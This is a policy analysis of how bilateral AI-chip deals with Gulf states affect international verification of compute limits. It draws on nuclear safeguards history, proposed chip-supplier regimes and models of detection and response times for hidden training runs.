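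A strike can destroy evidence too. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon said in September it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Ma notes in *Data centers under fire test Gulf sovereign AI ambitions* that only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres were affected, and argues that the system had absorbed the attack. But if a developer kept the logs and saved weights of a training run in one building, a strike there could make it impossible to check the run. A strike could also hide the diversion of chips, because inspectors would have to identify burnt remains to show that nobody had removed the chips beforehand.

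Some designs would let a host keep more of this secret. For sensitive sites, the draft treaty suggests more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. A register of chips also exposes fewer places than a register of data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to non-AI work, and that a duty to declare every site above about 5 MW could cover the government's classified networks.

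A host could go further and give inspectors only a hash of its list of addresses, adding a random number to the list before hashing so that nobody could test guesses against the hash. It would then reveal only the sites that inspectors picked at random. Inspectors would be more likely to miss a violation, because they would see only a few buildings and might never reach an empty one.

### The case that deals weaken verification

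The best-supported argument is that the records are closed to outsiders. None of the four published arrangements in the Gulf provides for sharing information with a third party. But records of commercial sales are usually closed too, so this evidence doesn't show that the deals are the reason outsiders can't see the records.

Another argument is that separate deals create competing standards. In the Axios article *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the deals suggested a move from multilateral coordination to "more transactional, bilateral diffusion diplomacy". That overstates how multilateral the earlier policy was. The AI Diffusion Rule was an American regulation, not an agreement among many states, and the government never enforced it.

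The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied similar conditions to many countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, and a trusted American company could have placed up to 7% of its compute in any one country. The November 2026 rule formally removed these provisions and the associated programme for approving data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

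There is good evidence that standards now differ. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires a list of certain remote users, while the July rule for approved recipients in the UAE doesn't. The November rule restores some consistency. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the supplier must presume a forbidden use if a data centre anywhere won't provide information about its customers. These differences would probably make an international inspectorate's work harder, but no such body has yet tried to combine the records.

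Deals may also give host states less reason to accept common rules. A country that already has 300,000 chips gains less from an agreement that offers chips in return for inspections. Just Security suggests that countries in South-East Asia may copy the Gulf states by courting both Washington and Beijing and freeing up capital and energy for data centres. No international register exists for a host to turn down, so the argument remains a prediction.

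This effect may not be strong. AI chips last three to five years, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, so a host with 300,000 would need 60,000 to 100,000 new ones a year just to replace them. Deliveries can also be slow. In May 2026, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that G42 had not yet received any of the chips from its 2025 agreement (Broadband Breakfast, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*, 2026). A host still waiting for most of its chips may accept further conditions to get them.

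The most serious concern for a future treaty is that a state could place compute in a friendly third country. If the United States and China agreed to limit training on their own territory, an American company could train in the Gulf instead, and a Chinese company could look for a similar partner. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would be large enough for this. Brookings notes that training depends much less on location than answering users' requests does, which makes it easier to move.

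The evidence suggests that this could happen, but not that anyone plans it. There is no treaty to evade, and cheap energy, available capital and quick permits are enough to explain the interest in the Gulf. Negotiators could reduce the problem by limiting the compute that a country's companies use anywhere in the world, but the verifier would then need to enter data centres in states that had not signed the agreement.

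### The case that deals help

A bilateral deal adds a commitment from the host government, which may make it easier for American officials to get access. Supporters can say this creates inspection rights where none existed, but the United States already required licences for chips going to the Gulf and could have attached conditions to them without a wider deal. The UAE's ambassador described regular audits, and Washington promised to monitor G42 and Humain, but the public has seen no audit results. Outside verifiers get no access.

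Washington also uses its bargaining power for other purposes. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes that the United States ask Gulf states to limit their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, replace Chinese cloud services and help finance American technology in poorer countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add possible demands about joint military exercises with China and votes at the United Nations. A host can refuse some requests, so each of these demands may reduce what the United States can obtain on inspections.

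An example from Lawfare suggests why promises about ownership need checking. G42 gave up its investments in Chinese companies in 2024, but they went to another investment vehicle controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, who also controls G42.

Deals may also concentrate chips at known sites, which would help satellite analysts and inspectors. The plans for Abu Dhabi support this, but the concentration may not last. According to Just Security, companies might want to divide the campus to reduce the risk of espionage. After the strikes, Mehdi Paryavi of the International Data Center Authority told Computer Weekly that operators should spread their risk over more locations. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer to divide chips among several companies, so that no single state-backed company can easily build a frontier model. That may be safer for the United States, but a verifier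 would have to deal with more companies.

The claim that American chips displace Chinese ones that would be sold without conditions has weaker support. Just Security cites reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2024 and would make about 400,000 in 2025. That was probably less than China needed. If Washington had refused to sell chips to a Gulf state in 2025, that state would therefore probably have had far fewer chips, since China was unlikely to have hundreds of thousands to spare. This could change as Chinese production grows.

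Shipments of American chips to Malaysia are a better example of supply without conditions. Until November 2026, companies could ship advanced chips there without the licence that Washington now requires. A deal there with reporting duties would have given the American government information that it later had to investigate Megaspeed to get.

People disagree about the deals largely because they compare them with different alternatives. If the 300,000 chips in the illustration had stayed in the United States, an outside verifier would not have seen them either, because no international register covers American data centres. Sending them abroad adds a second government that can refuse access. If the host would otherwise have bought the same chips commercially, a deal at least gives the supplier records that it could share later. A bilateral deal would be much worse than supply under common rules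 with international inspections. Nobody offered the Gulf states that option in 2025, but the United States and a host could still agree to let an international body see the totals, or enter the sites, as a condition of the next delivery.

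## What nuclear supply agreements did to nuclear inspection, and what could be copied

In the 1950s, the United States began supplying reactors and uranium under bilateral agreements, and American officials inspected them. It later handed these inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear trade offers decades of evidence on how supply deals affect inspection, including cases where they weakened it.

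### From American inspectors to the IAEA

After the United States announced its Atoms for Peace programme in December 1953, governments took nearly four years to create the IAEA and another three to agree its first inspection rules. The United States didn't want to wait, so it wrote inspection rights into its own supply agreements. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called this "an interim measure" in testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965).

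The inspections were mostly accounting. Inspectors compared the host's records with the commission's shipping records, counted the fuel elements in storage and checked any serial numbers. They used a portable gamma-ray detector to confirm that the fuel contained enriched uranium. The US government usually asked its embassy to notify the host about three weeks ahead, which would be far too much warning for a count of AI chips.

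From 1956, the agreements also included a clause on consulting about handing inspection over to an international agency. The first handover came in September 1963, when the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed an agreement. By April 1965, the IAEA had taken over inspection in 12 countries. Supply could stay bilateral. Israel had planned to get its reactor fuel through the IAEA but decided in December 1964 to keep buying it from the United States, and it still agreed to IAEA inspection.

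According to the IAEA's text of the three-party agreement with Iran, the United States suspended its right to inspect equipment and material for as long as they were on the IAEA's inventory for Iran, but kept its other rights under the supply agreement. Suspension is safer than cancellation because the American right to inspect an item would return if the item came off the inventory. The agreement took effect in 1969, and the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* lists a protocol of suspension from December 1974. By then Iran had accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material.

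The United States also opened some of its own reactors to inspection, partly to give the new inspectors practice. The IAEA inspected one of them, the Yankee power reactor, which could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year, three times between August 1964 and April 1965, twice without warning. During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons raised concerns about unequal treatment, and the United States offered to accept similar inspections at its civilian sites. DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* dates the resulting agreement to December 1980. If inspectors wanted to count a Gulf state's chips, that state could reasonably ask the United States to let them count chips in places like Virginia too.

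Early IAEA rules allowed up to six inspections a year at a reactor with a thermal output of 100 MW. These were meant to be frequent enough to detect the loss of 200 grams of fissionable material between inspections. Six evenly spaced inspections would be about 61 days apart. If a data centre were inspected on that schedule, at least one inspection would fall during any 90-day training run, but a developer with 38,600 chips could fit a 30-day run between two inspections.

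### How competition loosened the rules

Other countries wanted to sell reactors too. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001), a thesis based partly on American and British government archives, describes how exporters repeatedly gave up controls to win or keep customers. Britain sold power reactors to Italy and Japan without requiring inspection of the natural uranium that fuelled them. In December 1955 an American task force concluded that officials trying to outbid British and Soviet offers had given little or no thought to the diversion of material from power reactors.

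The United States had also limited exported fuel to 20% enrichment, which made it harder to use in a bomb. Britain had no such limit, and some research reactors worked better with more highly enriched fuel. The United States raised its limit to 90% in 1958. It then let western European countries run their own regional inspection system, EURATOM, although American officials knew that this would damage the IAEA's central role. In a paper included in the 1965 hearings, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission called competition among suppliers over safeguards a major threat to the whole system.

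Ozga judges these arrangements against plans from the 1940s for an international authority that would have managed nuclear energy itself. Governments had already failed to agree on such an authority, so the realistic alternative to a bilateral deal in 1955 may have been a sale with weaker inspection or none. The damage from competition among exporters is nonetheless well documented, because their own officials described it at the time.

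Soviet deals had no official inspections, but the Soviet Union took back spent fuel for processing, so buyers never extracted the plutonium. The closest equivalent for AI would be for the supplier to keep the chips in its own country and sell remote access. The supplier could then watch how customers used the chips, though an outside verifier would still need the supplier's permission to see anything.

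### Supplied items or the whole country

Inspectors who check only what a supplier has delivered can miss a weapons programme elsewhere in the same country. The American agreement with Israel covered a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq. It gave the IAEA no right to inspect the reactor at Dimona, which Israel had built with French help.

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, dealt with part of this problem. Its members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Under Article III.2, members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect the material involved. When the buyer was outside the treaty, this rule left everything else in the country uninspected.

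The United States closed that gap for its own exports in 1978. American law has since required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards before significant nuclear trade (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). Other exporters could still sell on easier terms. In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, adopted a similar rule that its members would supply reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities.

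If a host had 300,000 American chips and 100,000 Chinese ones, putting a rule like Article III.2 in the American deal would give international inspectors access to only the American chips. A rule like the one from 1992 would give them access to all 400,000, and to any chips the host made itself.

American nuclear agreements contain other terms that chip deals could copy. The buyer promises that inspections will continue for as long as the material exists and that it won't transfer anything without American consent. The conditions also apply to new material made in American-supplied reactors. If the buyer tests a bomb or ends its IAEA agreement, the United States can demand everything back. The president has to submit the text of each agreement to Congress with an unclassified assessment of the risks, and Congress gets 90 days of continuous session to review it. The public has seen mainly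 announcements of the Gulf chip deals.

### The exemption for India

India never joined the NPT. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not inspect it. The 1992 condition then shut India out of most nuclear trade because India would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors.

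The United States wanted to resume nuclear trade with India, and in September 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities. It put 14 of the 22 power reactors it was then running or building under IAEA inspection. Six of the 14 were already under inspection or due for it, so the deal added eight. The remaining eight of the 22, the fast breeder programme and the plants that made material for weapons stayed outside inspection.

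Supporters of the exemption could point to eight more inspected reactors. Critics objected that importing uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. Both were right, and they disagreed mainly about what would have happened without the exemption. France, Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada, Australia and Japan later signed nuclear agreements with India without requiring it to open its remaining facilities to inspectors.

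A chip agreement that exempted military sites would have the same weakness. The host could move civilian work onto American chips at its commercial data centres, which would free its other chips for a forbidden run at a military site.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan also has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already supplied Pakistan with one power reactor at Chashma and agreed to supply a second. It later supplied two more at Chashma and two larger ones at Karachi, and agreed in 2023 to build another at Chashma. China maintained that its earlier commitments to Pakistan covered the later Chashma reactors, and that the 1992 condition therefore did not apply to them.

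The IAEA inspects the power reactors China sold to Pakistan. It doesn't inspect the reactors at Khushab, where Pakistan makes plutonium for weapons, or the plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium for those weapons. The United States objected that the later sales were inconsistent with the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the group works by consensus and has no way to penalise a member, and China went ahead with the sales.

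The Indian exemption made American objections to China's reactor sales to Pakistan less convincing, but it probably didn't cause the sales, since China and Pakistan had discussed further reactors before 2008. The group's members weakened the condition by agreeing to an exception for India, and China weakened it by relying on its own reading of the rules. A group of chip suppliers would have to expect both agreed exceptions and members that interpret the rules for themselves.

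### Whether nuclear assistance spreads weapons

Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear trade helps spread nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries with such agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they also faced military threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers almost the same period but attributes the danger to a much narrower kind of help: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argues that civilian programmes give a country technical ability but also make a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging.

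The evidence on this is inconclusive. Fewer than ten countries acquired nuclear weapons in those fifty years, so judging one or two of them differently can change a result. Fuhrmann counts agreements, some of which led to few deliveries. A government may also have sought civilian help because it already wanted a bomb, in which case the agreement was a result of its plans.

Even a large relative effect can leave the absolute risk low. For illustration, if a country had a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme each year and an agreement tripled that chance, the risk over 20 years would rise from about 4% to 11%.

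None of the three studies examines whether supply deals weaken inspection, so they bear on chip deals only indirectly. Kroenig's distinction is still useful. A power reactor is one step away from weapons material, whereas an enrichment plant can produce it. A large cluster of AI chips is more like the enrichment plant, because its owner can use it directly for a forbidden training run. Evidence that ordinary reactor sales are fairly safe therefore does little to show that chip sales are safe.

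### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected the facilities Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers, and they discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors had been visiting before the war. Those earlier inspections checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but the inspectors had little authority to find out whether the declarations were complete.

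The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing one. States that adopt it:

- declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment;
- report exports and imports of specialised equipment;
- admit inspectors to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if the inspectors are already at the site;
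- let inspectors take samples from surfaces, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

If a state carries out both agreements faithfully, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country has stayed in peaceful use. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) counts 135 non-nuclear members of the NPT that had ratified the protocol by May 2023. A state that accepts wider inspection in return for a political bargain may end it when the bargain fails. Iran began to apply the protocol provisionally in January 2016 but stopped in February 2021, in response to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal.

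Supply deals now help spread the protocol. According to Kerr and Nikitin, a 2020 defence law stops the president from sending Congress the required risk assessment for a new nuclear agreement if the other government isn't applying the protocol. The administration can still send the assessment 90 days after explaining to Congress how the agreement serves American security.

Much of this would transfer to AI. States could declare chip imports, planned data centres and purchases of large cooling systems, and inspectors could visit undeclared buildings at a day's notice. But inspectors would have no equivalent of the surface samples. Enrichment tends to leave particles that laboratories can detect years later, while a finished training run leaves no such residue, and the operator can delete the logs.

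### How chips differ from nuclear material

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Consequence for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb | About 12,900 chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | A few missing chips matter less than a few missing kilograms |
| Lifetime | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years | Three to five years of use | The register changes constantly, but buyers keep coming back for more |
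| Remote use | A bomb-maker needs the material itself | A customer can rent chips from another country | Counting isn't enough, and inspectors have to check users |
| Owners | Mostly states and closely regulated utilities | Mostly private companies, many of which rent chips out | More parties have to consent, and more trade secrets are at risk |
| Speed of change | The amount needed for a bomb changes little | Faster chips and better algorithms arrive every year | Limits and procedures need frequent revision |

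The short lifetime of AI chips helps a supplier most. A country with a reactor and a stock of fuel can run it for years after deliveries stop, but a country that wants to stay at the frontier of AI must keep buying new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore presumes that governments will approve chip sales to states that join, but it would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

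Chips are also easier to identify than uranium, which an operator can dissolve or mix. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that chipmakers can design chips to report their location or lock if someone tampers with them. It suggests that China may start treating advanced chips like fissile material if the United States does. Ansari argues that such features only need to meet the standard IAEA inspectors work to, which is to make tampering evident rather than impossible.

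A right of return is a much weaker threat in a chip deal than in a nuclear one. The United States can ask for the return of uranium and the plutonium made from it, and a host that returns them no longer has them. It could ask for 35,000 chips back too, but the host could keep a copy of any model trained on them. The supplier therefore has to detect a violation earlier for the right of return to be useful.

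### A clause to hand over inspection

A chip deal could include a version of the 1956 clause. The supplier and the host would agree to discuss transferring inspection to a common inspectorate as soon as one exists. The three parties would then list the chips in an inventory, and the supplier would suspend its own counts of those chips. It could keep its other rights, such as approving customers and stopping deliveries.

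Inspection rules for AI compute could be written before the deals that use them. The IAEA's safeguards document of the 1960s had no legal force until a state accepted it in an agreement, which could do so by reference. Experts could draft standard rules for counting chips, sealing racks and challenging a declaration, and each new deal could adopt them in a sentence.

A supplier can transfer only the inspection rights it has. By 1963 the American government had been inspecting reactors abroad for years, but the published terms of the Gulf deals don't clearly give BIS a right to enter a data centre, so there may be little to transfer yet. American officials might also prefer to keep what they learn to themselves, although the transfers of the 1960s didn't stop the United States from using its own intelligence.

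### A chip suppliers' group

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes common export rules for AI chips. An oversight council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide which chips to control and who could buy how many. National export agencies would still issue the licences. The paper's precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states agree on lists of sensitive goods and enforce them through national law.

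Such a group would address the problem of the 1950s, when buyers could play suppliers off against one another. It would be most useful to a verifier if its members copied the 1992 condition and sold large numbers of chips only to countries that opened all their big data centres to inspection. But that condition would work only if there were an inspectorate to carry out the inspections.

Membership would also be a problem. The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration don't include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. Without China, a group could set rules for Nvidia's chips but not for Huawei's. If China joined, it would have a say over exceptions and might still not comply, as the Pakistani reactors showed.

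### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes combining export rules with an inspectorate. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The arrangement resembles Article III.2 of the NPT.

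The agreement would develop in four steps:

1. Suppliers give each advanced chip an identifier and record transfers in a register, which could start with reports from only six companies.
2. Each company that handles a chip becomes responsible for it until the next one takes over, and auditors make random checks.
3. Members require security features on new chips, such as location checks or limits on how many chips can work together.
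4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

The agency would begin with shared tests of AI models and add data centre inspections last. Inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering with their monitoring features, which would protect trade secrets but reveal little about undeclared sites.

Belfield argues that chip supply is easier to control than nuclear supply. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company dominates many steps of chip production. The chips to be controlled are also fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls would not affect most of the industry.

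Parts of this case are now out of date. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China contradicts Belfield's description of diversion as relatively small and insignificant. Belfield also names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent limits on their access. The United States has since promised both countries chips without asking them to join any international scheme, so a future agreement would have less to offer them until those chips need replacing.

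China is the harder problem. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Such an agency might stop allies from undercutting one another, but it would not give China a reason to trust what happens in American or Gulf data centres, or give the United States access to Chinese ones.

### The Uppsala proposal

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an institution 5% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47% of the time. These inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other did.

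These figures show what negotiators chose, but not whether it worked. They do fit the practical argument that two states can inspect each other but a hundred would need a very complicated timetable, and that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as political.

The proposal is for a new organisation with three layers. The first is a global network that would collect power data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services, and measurements that operators volunteer. It is modelled on the body that monitors the nuclear test ban, which has 337 facilities worldwide. The second is a body of inspectors who would visit the largest sites routinely, and any site where the data looked odd or a member had asked for a check. It is modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 inspectors and long experience with private industry. The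 third is a rule that some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that it would not depend on a government being willing to accuse a state with powerful allies.

An automatic trigger for inspections needs a low rate of false alarms. A jump in electricity use has many more innocent explanations than an explosion detected by a seismic station. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly indicate AI training. If a network monitored 1,000 large sites and 2% of them gave a false alarm each month, inspectors would make 20 unnecessary visits a month.

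Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Inspectors would have to judge whether a use is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a banned chemical. They would also be expensive to retain, because a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while IAEA and chemical-weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000. Procedures would need constant revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months.

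### What each design asks of supplier and host

| Design | Supplier | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer clause | Obtains inspection rights, then suspends them; shares serial numbers | Accepts a common body's inspectors in place of the supplier's |
| Suppliers' group | Gives up the freedom to offer easier terms than its competitors | Meets the common conditions of sale |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Refuses large sales to states that the agency hasn't cleared; keeps the register | Adopts the agency's standards, tracks its chips and admits auditors |
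| Uppsala proposal | Provides export data; accepts inspection of its own data centres if it joins | Provides power and cloud data; accepts visits that no government requested |

A transfer clause needs agreement from the fewest governments, since one supplier and one host can write it into their next deal. When G42's licence-free approval comes up for renewal in April 2027, BIS could ask for a right to count the chips and a commitment to discuss transferring that right to an international inspectorate. No such inspectorate exists, but the IAEA didn't exist either when the United States first wrote a transfer clause in 1956.

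## From a detected violation to a response

A government or inspectorate that sees a warning sign, such as missing chips or an unexplained 60 MW load, still has to confirm it, find out who is responsible, decide what to do and act. A response can stop a violation only if all of this fits into the time the violator needs:

**time to detect + confirm + attribute + decide + act < time to complete the violation**

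Most research on verification concerns how to detect violations. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, analyze detection but leave open what response would deter a violator.

### How long a hidden run takes

Suppose a state has hidden 30,000 Blackwell-class chips and wants to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training above that level. On the earlier assumptions, the chips together do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second:

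**10²⁷ FLOP ÷ (3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 386 days**

These chips are equivalent to about 75,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of that size. If a better training method halves the compute needed for the same model, the run takes 193 days, and a second halving shortens it to 96.

The table shows how many days remain when inspectors discover the run. It assumes that the state starts just after an inspection and that the next inspection is certain to find the chips.

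| Inspections | 386-day run | 193-day run | 96-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21 days left | Finished 172 days earlier | Finished 269 days earlier |
| Quarterly (every 91 days) | 295 days left | 102 days left | 5 days left |
| Continuous, with an alarm after a week | 379 days left | 186 days left | 89 days left |

It is generous to assume that inspectors would certainly find a hidden site, since routine inspections go to declared ones. Suppose instead that each quarterly search has a 50% chance of finding the chips and that the other parties need 100 days to respond. Three searches would come early enough to stop the 386-day run, giving an 88% chance of stopping it. Only one would come early enough to stop the 193-day run, so the chance falls to 50%. The 96-day run would finish before the other parties could respond.

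Two other proposals set their bans at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips would reach the first total in about four days and the second in about nine hours. No practical inspection schedule could interrupt a run that short, so verifiers would have to find the chips before the state used them.

### How long confirmation and a decision take

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections, which can cover undeclared sites, suggest how quickly inspectors could confirm a suspicion. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It must bring the team to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of arrival, according to treaty text published by the US government. If the two sides disagree on the perimeter, they have another 72 hours to negotiate, after which the accused state's version applies (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against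 Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). These limits add up to five days.

Inspectors in Syria waited much longer for access. On 19 January 2017, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) notified Syria that it would inspect the Barzah research centre ten days later. Syria asked to postpone the inspection, citing security, and the inspectors got in on 25 February. The OPCW's governing council had ordered this inspection. It was not a challenge inspection, but a state could delay one in the same way. A five-week delay would use up the 21 days that yearly inspection leaves.

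The OPCW sent a fact-finding team within five days of the chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The team couldn't enter the town until almost a week after it arrived in Syria, and its final report came out on 1 March 2019, nearly 11 months after the attack. The report confirmed that someone had used a toxic chemical containing chlorine. It didn't identify the attacker, because attribution was outside the team's mandate.

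Attribution could be even harder for compute. If inspectors find a forbidden run in a Gulf data centre, the host government, the American operator and a foreign tenant may blame one another. The inspectors would need customer records and access logs before anyone could decide whom to punish.

Governments with their own intelligence can act before inspectors have reported, but this makes the evidence easier to dispute. The United States, France and Britain bombed three Syrian sites, including Barzah, a week after the Douma attack. The OPCW's two previous inspections of Barzah had found no sign of a violation, although Greengarden points out that Syria had time to move anything incriminating.

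A state that expects to be caught could also leave the agreement legally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The notice would give the other parties time to expand their own capacity. In four months, the 30,000 hidden chips could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a third of the run.

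### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two rival countries would have reason to keep an agreement to pause AI development. In the scenario, one country is six months ahead. Both stop making more capable AI for a planned 36 months but continue safety research, and either can secretly resume development.

If the follower resumes while the leader stays paused, it catches up in 12 months. This is longer than the original six-month gap because, at first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

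Both countries pay for monitoring, which may uncover a secret programme at any time. More monitoring raises the chance of discovery each month but costs them more. If the leader learns of the secret programme in time, it restarts its own programme and the two countries race openly.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an advance that the other side doesn't answer, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. The units are arbitrary. Cooperation then has to meet two conditions:

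- **Deterrence.** A cheat loses 2.2 if the other side finds out in time, and gains 0.7 over cooperation if it doesn't. Cheating stops paying once the chance of a timely discovery reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.
- **Affordability.** Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

At Gan's assumed price, spending 1.5 on monitoring would uncover a secret programme after 18 months on average. The chance of discovery would reach 32% after 6.89 months, so the agreement holds only as long as the follower would need at least that long to catch up.

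That time gets shorter during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to use, while the leader's models are no better than when the pause began.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
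| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, when the cost of monitoring reaches 1.5. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than cooperation is worth.

### How much the 18.9 months depend on assumptions

The date changes a great deal when Gan varies one assumption at a time.

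| Change | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | It never holds |
| Both countries commit to equal safety research | Month 25.5 |

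The restart delay matters most for the response. A two-month delay is shorter than the time the OPCW took to report on Douma, and a leader that had to build a new data centre first would need longer to restart. If we interpolate between Gan's figures, a four-month delay would end cooperation at about month 4.

Gan acknowledges that some of the values behind the payoffs are not based on evidence, so 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. The standard of deterrence is also low, since a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. Few governments would accept that risk to their security. To reduce the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

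The leader's threat to restart may not be believable either. In the scenario Gan uses for the physical side of the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would at first rather fall behind than race. Safety research during the pause would make a race less dangerous, but cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan also treats being overtaken by the follower as a decisive loss for the leader. In the same calculations, however, a leader that waits the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. Being overtaken would therefore be decisive only if the follower's temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for military advantage.

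The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. If the agreement also froze both countries' chip stocks, compute growth would no longer shrink the window, although better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time. Every delivery to a state under a supply deal during a pause shortens the time that others have to respond to a violation by that state.

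### What a supplier can do about delivered chips

Finke describes two kinds of response in the literature on AI agreements. One is the usual diplomatic response, such as sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. In the other, each party would hold a digital key that the others' AI infrastructure needs, and could stop a violator's chips by withholding it. No such key system exists, and Finke assumes that the main consequence for a violator would be damage to its reputation.

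A supplier state has more options than other governments, but most of them affect future chips more than existing ones.

| Response | Effect on chips already delivered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | None until the existing ones fail or become outdated | The host may already have enough |
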